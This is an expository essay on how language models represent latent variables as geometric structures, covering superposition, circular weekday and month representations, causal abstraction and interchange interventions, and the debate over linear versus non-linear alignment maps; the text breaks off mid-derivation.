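# The latent variables inside language models and their geometry

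## How a language model stores information as points in space

When asked "What month is six months after August?", a capable language model answers "February". In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, computes this answer. They found that the model adds six to eight, because August is the eighth month, and holds the sum, 14, before converting it to a month. The sum is a latent variable, a quantity that the model represents and uses but that is not itself the answer. To look for such variables, one has to know where a model stores its numbers and how a list of numbers can represent a month or a sum.

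### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often whole words. Its one task is to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. To write a sentence, it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Current models mostly do this with an architecture called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps. The model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers per token. That row then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part lets each position use information from earlier positions, so what the model computed at "August" can reach the end of the question. The feed-forward part, also called the MLP, works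 on each position separately. It multiplies the numbers by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix.

Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its result to the numbers already there:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attention}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the list of numbers at one token position after layer $l$. The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each part. This running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers exchange information through it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, so a middle layer can write a sum that a layer near the end reads.

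An activation is the list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, which is typical for a model of roughly its size. A ten-token question therefore produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. Just as two numbers give a point on a map, 4,096 numbers give a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where distances and angles follow the same formulas as on paper. Researchers call the arrangement of these points relative to one another the geometry of the model. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would give a model that behaves identically.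 It therefore makes more sense to study directions and distances than individual coordinates.

The prediction comes from the last token position, the only one that has access to the whole text. The model multiplies the final activation there by a last matrix, the unembedding, and gets one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

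$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Only differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a lead of three makes it about 20 times as probable.

### Concepts as directions

The unembedding suggests how an activation might store information. Each token has a column in that matrix, which can be seen as a direction in the space of activations, and the token's logit grows with how far the activation extends along that direction. Much of the research on language models has assumed that the intermediate layers represent concepts in general the same way. In this linear picture, a concept is a direction, and its strength is how far the activation extends along it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known example, from older models that assigned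 one list of numbers to each word. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as one would expect if gender and royalty were two directions that add together.

An activation is a sum $s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + \dots$, where each $d_i$ is a direction of length one and $s_i$ is the strength of the matching concept. If the directions are perpendicular, the dot product of the activation and $d_i$ equals $s_i$.

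A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model surely deals with more concepts than that. But the space has room for many more directions that are nearly perpendicular. Two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions typically meet within about one degree of a right angle. Superposition means using such nearly perpendicular directions to store more concepts than there are dimensions. This causes interference between concepts. If two directions meet at 85 degrees, a concept present with strength 10 along one also produces a faint signal of strength 0.9 along the other. Interference does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once, because the faint signals then rarely add up and the model's non-linear steps can filter them out.

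Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. They trained a network to compress a list of made-up features into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. With five features and two dimensions, and all the features present most of the time, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When they made the features rare, the network stored extra ones at angles other than ninety degrees. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers say it is unclear what carries over to real models. Superposition is still a hypothesis about language models, but most later methods build on it.

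Some versions of the linear picture claim more than others. The speaker in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* called it "widely believed folk wisdom" and counted at least three things that people have meant by it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) separate the claim that an activation is a sum of a few representations from a very large set from the claim that each of those representations lies along a single line. They accept the first claim and dispute the second.

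### Four tools

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most after that, and so on. Researchers can plot the activations along two or three of these directions to see how they are arranged. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) applied PCA to a model's activations on sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The first component mostly tracked the clock time, and the second and third together arranged the seven days in a ring. PCA measures only how much the activations vary along a direction, so it can't show what the model does with that direction.

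A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a variable, such as the weekday a sentence mentions, from a language model's activations. If the probe succeeds on sentences it has not seen, the activations contain information about the variable, but the language model may not use it.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to handle superposition. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately while using few features at once. For the open model Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 features, sixteen times the number of dimensions in the model's activations.

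Steering means changing an activation while the model runs to change its output. In the usual method, described in Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, researchers take the average activation over several true statements, subtract the average over similar false ones, and add the difference to an activation as a "truthfulness" vector. This should work robustly if truthfulness is a direction, but if it has a more complicated shape, adding the vector may do nothing or make the output incoherent.

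### The weekday circle

The day of the week is the standard example of a variable with a more complicated shape. Researchers already knew of circles in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, which is addition that starts again from zero after a fixed number, like hours on a clock. Engels and colleagues then looked for circles in models trained on ordinary text, in work they circulated in 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

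They began with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. They grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder by similarity, kept only the part of each activation that one group accounted for, and plotted it with PCA. In one group, the seven days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, as did the twelve months in another group and the years of the twentieth century in a third. The circles mostly appeared in the second and third components, because the first tracked how strongly the group was present. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

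A single direction cannot represent this circular arrangement. On a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days are as far apart as possible, although they are neighbours in the week. Placing them next to each other takes two coordinates that are meaningful only together, and the paper gives a statistical criterion for when two coordinates are inseparable in this way. The circle lies in a flat plane inside the larger space, so it is still linear in a wider sense, which is why the title includes the word "one-dimensionally".

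A plot shows that the circle exists but not whether a model uses it. To test this, Engels and colleagues set two tasks, one about days of the week and one about months. A weekday prompt reads "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and the month prompts are similar. Seven days and seven durations make 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months and twelve durations make 144 month prompts.

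| Model | Weekday prompts correct (of 49) | Month prompts correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

An answer counted as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit among the possible ones, so guessing would score about 7 on days and 12 on months. GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so having them is not enough for a model to do calendar arithmetic. The two larger models failed at the same sums when they were written in bare form, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

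The intervention used those two larger models. At the token for the starting day, Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to their top five principal components and trained a probe to map each one to a point on a circle of radius one, with day number $\alpha$ (Monday is 0, Tuesday 1) going to

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

Then they ran the model on a prompt and moved the point. In "Two days from Monday is", for instance, they replaced Monday's position on the circle with Thursday's and checked whether the model now favoured Saturday over Wednesday. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, because other parts of it might also encode the original day and counteract the change. Testing every prompt with every alternative starting day or month took 294 trials for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

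In the early layers, moving the point on the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually had more effect than swapping only the five principal components. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer averaged 2.58 logits above the old one, or odds of about 13 to 1. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, because by then the model has already copied the day from the original position to the last token of the prompt.

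They also moved the point to places that match no weekday, using a grid of a hundred angles and a range of distances from zero to twice the radius. In Mistral 7B, the answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

As far as the team knew, this was the first time anyone had shown that a circular representation of a concept affects what a language model outputs. I would not generalize the result beyond what the experiment tested.

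The trials change the model's starting day. They show that the circle alone can encode that day when the rest of the activation is blank, but not that the model adds two days by moving the point two steps around the circle.

Engels and colleagues suspected that models do something of that kind in later layers, and they also thought the circle was continuous. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Other researchers have since disputed both points, but not that the days lie in a circle. Gupta and colleagues argue that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a ring, and Feucht and colleagues argue that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic without using the circle.

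## What separates a latent variable from an output variable

In the weekday experiment, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day, which is stated in the prompt. The starting day is an input variable because anyone can read its value in the text. An output variable's values are the possible answers, such as the seven weekdays when a question asks for a weekday. Latent variables come between input and output variables. The question about six months after August involves all three kinds.

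| Quantity | Value | Kind of variable |
|---|---|---|
| Months to add | 6 | input |
| Number of the starting month | 8 | input |
| Sum | 14 | latent |
| Remainder after subtracting 12 | 2 | latent, if the model computes it at all |
| Answer | February | output |

A person would probably subtract 12 from 14 and then name the second month. Llama-3.1-8B may skip the subtraction, since it could have learned directly that 14 means February. Even if it does represent 2, the numbers 1 to 12 match the twelve months one to one, so it would be hard to tell a representation of 2 from a representation of February. The sum is easier to distinguish from the answer because sums of 2, 14 and 26 all lead to February. A model that represents 14 therefore has information that its answer leaves out.

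Latent variables come in at least four kinds. An intermediate result, such as the sum, is a value the model computes once and converts into something else. A running count changes as the text goes on. For example, a model that writes lines of a fixed width needs to track how many characters the current line holds, though it never prints the number. A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden causes that could have produced the text so far, such as who wrote it. A disposition is a state that affects many outputs at once, such as a tendency to refuse requests or a state that works like an emotion. Sums and counts are the easiest to study because arithmetic gives the correct value for every prompt. The correct value of a belief depends on assumptions about how the text was produced, and a disposition may have no correct value.

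Output variables are easier still, and the best measurements of geometry concern them. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged its activations over all prompts with the same answer and drew smooth curves through the averages. Distances along these curves closely matched the distances between the model's output distributions. But the activations came from layer 28 of 32, so close to the logits that they may encode little more than the answer. An activation that is about to become "probably Wednesday, perhaps Tuesday or Thursday" would be expected to lie between the activations for Tuesday and Thursday, whatever the earlier layers computed.

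The earlier computation can look different. At the last token of the prompt, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of answers before layers 22 to 25, although the model combines its two inputs at layer 18. Someone who studied only layer 28 would see a circle of months and have no reason to suspect that the model had used ordinary addition.

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their tasks the expected outputs are the concepts themselves, so the outputs show the structure directly. They leave abstract concepts such as refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work, along with what they call intermediate algorithmic variables. Their example is an object's shape, which an image model computes to predict the object's weight.

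### Decodable, represented, used

When researchers report that they have found a variable inside a model, they may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the variable is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict its value from the activations. Suppose an activation holds the 6 along one direction and the 8 along another. A probe that adds the two strengths will output 14, so it decodes the sum before the model has added anything. A more powerful probe can do more of the computation itself, and the activations nearly always contain the information it needs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) shows that in a transformer with random initial weights, different inputs almost surely produce different activations at every layer, ignoring rounding. No information about the prompt is lost, so in principle a probe could compute from the activation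 anything computable from the prompt.

A stronger claim is that the model represents the variable in a stable form, so that the same value produces the same pattern wherever it occurs. The pattern for 14, for example, should be alike in a question about months and in "6+8=". A probe that only adds up the inputs of a month question may fail this test, because the inputs of a plain sum can lie along different directions.

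The third claim is that the model uses the variable. This means that later steps read it, and that changing it changes the output as we would expect from its role.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a variable is decodable but unused. An ordinary English language model is given one extra neuron, whose value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe can decode the subject's gender perfectly from this neuron, which represents it in the same way in every sentence. But the neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's output is the same as it was without the neuron on every input.

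Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for saying that a part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, a network that judges whether two shapes are the same might respond to two different shapes by entering the state it normally enters for identical ones. If it answers wrongly as a result, it makes sense to call that state mistaken. The idle gender neuron could have the wrong sign without causing any errors, because the network doesn't use it.

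### Swapping a variable between two runs

To show that a model uses a variable, researchers have to change it and predict what will happen. The theory behind such predictions is causal abstraction, an account of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. It treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, that is, as sets of variables in which fixed functions compute some variables from others. An intervention overrides one of these functions, for example by holding a variable at a chosen value. Geiger and colleagues write the central condition as

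$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as making the matching change in the algorithm. Many different algorithms give the same answers to ordinary prompts, so agreement on those isn't enough.

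The usual test is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it has on another prompt. It can test, for example, whether a certain layer and token position carry the sum.

1. Run the model on "six months after October" and save the activation at the suspected site.
2. Run it on "six months after August" and, at the same site, overwrite the activation with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and read the answer.
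4. Make the same change in the algorithm. October gives a sum of 6 + 10 = 16, which replaces the 14. Subtracting 12 leaves 4, so the algorithm answers April.

If the site carries the sum, the model should answer April instead of February. Unfortunately, it should also answer April if the site carries only the starting month, because six months after October is April. A prompt with a different number of months makes a better source. Copying from "three months after October" into the August question leads to these predictions:

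| What the site carries | Value copied | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | none | February |
| The starting month | October | April |
| The number of months to add | 3 | November |
| The sum | 13 | January |
| The answer | January | January |

The sum and the answer still lead to the same prediction. Separating them requires copying the activation into a prompt where 13 and January have different effects, such as a plain addition problem. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from "six months after August" into addition prompts, the expected output was 14, and copying from month questions never raised the probability of a month. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both sums correspond to September. Copying an activation supports a claim about a variable only to the extent that rival variables would have produced a different output.

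### Learning which part to swap

The steps above overwrite a whole activation, which holds much besides the sum. A sharper test would replace only the part that carries the sum, which is unlikely to be a handful of individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues recount work on a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Two pairs of matching objects do, and so do two pairs of mismatched objects. The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the results. The researchers could not match groups of neurons to these steps, but they found the steps after rotating the space of activations.

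Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. The researcher chooses a small number of dimensions $k$ and looks for a matrix $R$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length one. With $h_o$ for the original activation and $h_c$ for the one from the other prompt, the swap is

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o)$$

The term $R^{\top} h_c$ gives the other prompt's position along the $k$ directions, and $R^{\top} h_o$ gives the original position. Adding the difference replaces the original position with the other prompt's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

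The model's weights stay fixed during training. For each pair of prompts, the hypothesized algorithm determines the answer the model should give after the swap, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make that answer more probable. The researcher then tests the learned subspace on new pairs, and the share of swaps that yield the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. For calendar months, Feucht and colleagues tried subspaces of up to eight dimensions, out of 4,096.

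Such a swap can create an activation that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for cases where the natural activations form a simple shape. For example, if they fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point about $1.4r$ from the centre, outside the disc. The paper also reports measurements for DAS and two other common kinds of intervention, all of which produced activations that differed from natural ones.

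An unnatural activation can be harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies by a matrix $W$ and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, the layer's result doesn't change. But an unnatural activation can also set off computations that the model never performs on real text, and these may happen to produce the predicted answer. Grant and colleagues reduced this risk by adding a training penalty that keeps swapped activations close to natural ones. In a model with seven billion parameters, the penalty brought the activations closer without lowering accuracy. However, it doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that this is difficult because nobody knows in advance which swaps in a real network succeed for the right reason.

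### If the map may be anything

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to isolate the variables, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function. One could use such a function to convert activations into new coordinates, make the swap there and convert the result back. Sutter and colleagues call this function an alignment map and prove that if it can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task.

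The proof needs five assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as finite texts are. Different inputs must give different activations at every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some activation that would produce it. The steps of the algorithm must fit onto the layers in order, and the network must solve the task. Most of these assumptions are roughly true of language models.

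Each activation identifies the prompt it came from, so a sufficiently complicated map can in effect run the algorithm itself. It can compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap, then select an activation that makes the network output that answer.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one latent variable, which records whether the completed text repeats the two names in the same order or in reverse. The team tested it on open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger ones learn the task. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on models of every size with random weights, although these models couldn't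 do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

Researchers therefore face the dilemma in the paper's title. They may miss variables that the model stores in some other form if they allow only linear maps, but the test can't fail if they allow any map. They may have missed little so far by using only linear maps. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, and the weekday circle lies in a plane that a linear map can isolate. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

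### How far the replies go

Sutter and colleagues themselves point out that their theorem proves a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When they used one set of names for training and another for testing, accuracy was low. This is a good reason to require that a map work on prompts unlike those in training. Holding out a random share of the same kind of prompt is not enough, because the maps for random networks passed that test. The swaps between month questions and plain sums are more convincing, since Feucht and colleagues trained their subspaces on each task separately.

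Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's skill, while a complex non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. This favours linear maps, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may partly learn the task.

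*Parasite Features* weakens the case for them further. In the model with the idle gender neuron, some other direction in the same layer might control whether the next verb is singular or plural. The genders differ by 2 on the neuron, so a swap from a masculine to a feminine subject along the diagonal halfway between the neuron's direction and the verb direction moves the activation by 1 along each. If the shift along the verb direction is large enough, "the man" takes "are" after the swap. By the usual test, the model then makes verbs plural after feminine subjects, though it never does so without the swap.

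Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in real models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for a "carry" variable in two-digit addition, which records whether the last digits add up to more than 9. The variable is plausible and came from an established benchmark. Copying the carry from 18 + 11, which has none, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Plain rotations had failed to find a subspace where this worked reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates found one.

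In the resulting plane, problems with and without a carry were separated along one direction, and moving an activation along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. The carry was decodable and passed the swap test, but deleting the plane lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1. The researchers note that this small drop does not settle how much the model relies on the plane, because models can compensate for missing parts.

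An earlier version of this dispute was about directions that have no effect in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues argued that swaps relying on these directions create illusions. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under their definition. Sutter and colleagues regard those illusions as a special case of the ones they describe. A parasite can also combine two directions that are both active in normal text, as long as the model doesn't connect them.

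Wurgaft and colleagues suggest a different restriction: fit a curve or surface to the activations that a model produces naturally, and treat positions along it, its intrinsic coordinates, as the variables to change. The results of swaps then can't shape the map to suit the algorithm, because the fit uses only natural activations. The altered activations also stay close to natural ones, which addresses much of the problem that Grant and colleagues raised.

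This seems to improve on flexible maps, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order of the weekdays and grouped the activations by the correct answer before they fitted a curve. For a latent variable, researchers would have to group prompts by a value they only suspect, and any decodable variable would then yield some curve, even if the model doesn't use it. The restriction rules out maps that compute the algorithm themselves, but not the idle gender neuron, which takes only natural values. It therefore addresses the theorem better than it addresses *Parasite Features*. Researchers still need something like the deletion test to show that the model depends on a variable.

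### Fourteen or its remainders

Even if a site passes all of these tests for the sum, we can still ask how the model represents it. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama represents the sum as positions on several circles, which correspond to remainders. For example, dividing 14 by 2, 5 and 10 leaves remainders of 0, 4 and 4. The numbers 4, 24 and 34 leave the same remainders, but a position on a circle of period 50 would distinguish all four numbers. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only about seven degrees apart, so the shorter periods would still help to tell 14 from 13 or 15. Together, such remainders identify every sum the month questions can produce, so they carry the same information as the sum itself.

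Causal abstraction alone gives no reason to prefer either description. Geiger and colleagues point out that any one-to-one recoding of a causal model's variables gives another causal model that is just as exact. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is.

The descriptions can still differ in how naturally they fit the mechanism. Geiger and colleagues compare two circuits that judge whether two pairs show the same relation. One checks each pair and compares the results. The other checks the first pair, then computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step and passes it on. The variables of each circuit can be translated into those of the other without loss. But changing the result for the first pair takes one override in the first circuit, whereas in the second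 it means fixing one function and rewriting another. It is doubtful whether the second circuit carries out the first's step-by-step procedure, and the answer depends on which translations one allows.

By this standard, a model's own variables are the ones that its parts compute and read separately. The remainders seem to qualify, because Feucht and colleagues found separate groups of neurons that each compute the sum for one period. But no short period is enough to identify February, so the later layers have to combine several. "Fourteen" is then a reasonable higher-level description of what the remainders represent together.

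A model's mistakes are further evidence, because they depend on how it stores a number. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from the August question into addition prompts, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose. These numbers are far apart but leave the same remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10. A model that stores remainders would be more likely to make this mistake than one that stores the sum as a single magnitude. A model that stores decimal digits and leaves out the hundreds could also make it, and the researchers tentatively attribute the mistake to sums in calendar questions being too small to need a hundreds place.

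## Why related values end up on curves and surfaces

Language models represent remainders, weekdays and months on circles, and the years of a century on a curve with two ends. These shapes must come from patterns in the text or from calculations the model learns to perform, because the design of a transformer doesn't impose them. Its weights start out random, and training changes them only to predict the next token better. A plot alone rarely shows whether a shape comes from the text or from a learned calculation.

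### When two coordinates form one feature

A plane may hold one two-dimensional concept, or two unrelated concepts that each need a single direction. Engels and colleagues wanted a test that tells these cases apart. They treat a feature as a function that gives each input it applies to a point in a space of one or more dimensions, and they look at how often each point occurs across ordinary text. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes divides its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions. One condition is that the parts are statistically independent:

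$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$$

The other is that the distribution is a mixture of two pieces that never overlap, with $b$ always zero in one of them:

$$p(a,b)=w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b)+(1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

Here $w$ is the share of inputs in the first piece, and $\delta(b)$ means that $b=0$ for every input in that piece. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way.

Latitude and longitude fail the test, at least in the idealized case where a place's latitude gives no information about its longitude. Dog breed also fails if the model gives each breed its own direction, because an activation for "poodle" then has no component along the "beagle" direction.

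A circle passes this test. If a point on a circle of radius one centered at the origin has a first coordinate of 1, its second must be 0, so the two coordinates are not independent. Rotating the circle leaves it unchanged, so the same is true for any other choice of axes. The circle isn't a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, which are a negligible fraction of a continuous circle.

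The seven days of the week are harder to classify with a yes-or-no test, because a line through two of seven equally common points contains two sevenths of the data. Real activations also scatter around their ideal positions. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced the test with two scores. The separability index is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a thin band around any single line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

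Engels and colleagues applied both scores to 1,000 groups of sparse-autoencoder features from GPT-2. In a combined ranking, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the scores differently dropped the months to 105th. So the scores are useful for finding candidates, but a high rank doesn't prove much. The definition is also purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. It describes how activations are distributed in a body of text, and a different selection of text could change whether a feature meets it. In a set of towns along a diagonal coastline, for example, latitude and longitude would no longer be independent.

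### Order, distance and bending

The test for irreducibility doesn't determine where each value should lie. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) address this by starting from the concept. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between each pair. For the years 1900 to 1999, the distance could be the difference in years. For calendar dates, it could be the number of days between them by the shorter way round the year, so that 31 December is one day from 1 January. Under this definition, a map of places counts as one two-dimensional feature, although the test for irreducibility might split it in two.

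The first assumption is that a continuous function $\phi$ maps each value $z$ to a different point $\phi(z)$ in activation space. Each $\phi(z)$ has length one because the theory handles the feature's strength separately. If the set of values is also closed and bounded, the points form a shape with the same topology as that set.

Topology covers only what survives stretching and bending without tearing or gluing, such as which values are neighbours and whether the ends of a curve meet. It doesn't determine intrinsic distance, which is length measured along the curve, or extrinsic geometry, which is how the curve bends in the surrounding space. Crumpling a string changes only its extrinsic geometry, while stretching one side of a rubber band changes its intrinsic distances but keeps its topology.

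To say something about distance, Modell and colleagues add a second assumption, about cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two activations, which is 1 when they point the same way. For values $z$ and $z'$ that are close together, they assume that it depends only on the distance $d$ between the values:

$$\text{cosine similarity}\big(\phi(z),\phi(z')\big)=g\big(d(z,z')^2\big)$$

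The function $g$ must be smooth and must decrease at zero, but it can otherwise be anything. It follows that every path along the curve of activations has the length of the matching path through the concept, multiplied by a constant:

$$\text{length in activation space}=\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\times\text{length in the concept}$$

Two points of length one with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart. When two values are a small distance $d$ apart, the similarity of their points is about $1+g'(0)d^2$, where $g'(0)$ is negative, so the points are about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ apart. A long path is a chain of such small steps, all with the same constant, so its total length scales by that constant too. The assumption concerns only nearby values, so the curve can bend in any way that preserves these small distances, and the straight-line distance between the points for remote values may be a poor measure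 of how far apart the values are.

Modell and colleagues tested this on colours, dates and years. For colours and dates they used an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a passage into one list of 3,072 numbers. For years they used activations from GPT-2, processed with a sparse autoencoder as in the work of Engels and colleagues. As expected, the colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, the dates formed a loop in calendar order, and the years formed a curve. The years' positions along the curve matched their true order almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

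The results for distances were less consistent. The researchers linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between points along these links. For dates, route length was nearly proportional to the number of days between them, with a correlation of 0.97. The match was weaker for colours. For years, route length did not match the number of years between points, because recent years lay further apart than early ones. The fit rose to 0.99 when the researchers placed each year at $\log(2019-\text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910.

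A logarithmic scale is plausible for a model trained on text that covers the recent past most heavily. But Modell and colleagues adopted it after the plain scale had failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than if they had predicted the logarithmic scale in advance. Simple distances also fitted the text embeddings only after they had reduced the embeddings to a few principal components, and the components they dropped often had a clear structure too. Guessing a distance by hand would be even harder for a concept such as emotion. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses probes to look for such shapes.

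Modell and colleagues offer a working hypothesis for why the curves bend, based on what would be useful to a model. The next layer reads an activation largely through weighted sums. If the values lie on a gentle arc, a weighted sum can recover the value itself, but not its square or a quantity that rises and falls several times over the range. Bending the curve through more dimensions lets a weighted sum recover these quantities too.

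### From word counts to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that a circle can form for a simpler reason. They begin with word-embedding models such as word2vec, which assign one list of numbers to each word and learn only from how often words occur near each other. The relevant measure for two words $i$ and $j$ is

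$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding the two words near each other and $P_iP_j$ is what it would be by chance. $M_{ij}$ is 0 for words that meet as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that meet three times as often. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that training makes the dot product of two words' lists approximately equal to $M_{ij}$. The geometry of the words therefore follows from the table of these values.

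Suppose that for weekdays, $M_{ij}$ depends only on how many days apart two days are. Take the invented values 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 days. No two days are further apart than three, because the week wraps around. With the days in order from Monday to Sunday, the table is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6&0.3&0.2&0.2&0.3&0.6\\0.6&1&0.6&0.3&0.2&0.2&0.3\\0.3&0.6&1&0.6&0.3&0.2&0.2\\0.2&0.3&0.6&1&0.6&0.3&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.3&0.6&1&0.6&0.3\\0.3&0.2&0.2&0.3&0.6&1&0.6\\0.6&0.3&0.2&0.2&0.3&0.6&1\end{pmatrix}$$

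Each row of the matrix is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. This makes the matrix circulant. To find the shape it implies, we need its eigenvectors, which are the lists of seven numbers that the matrix only rescales. Each eigenvector's rescaling factor is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues give the directions along which the words vary most.

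The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. Number the days $j$ from 0 to 6 and try $v_j=\cos(2\pi j/7)$, which completes one cycle per week. Multiplying by $M$ gives, for day $j$,

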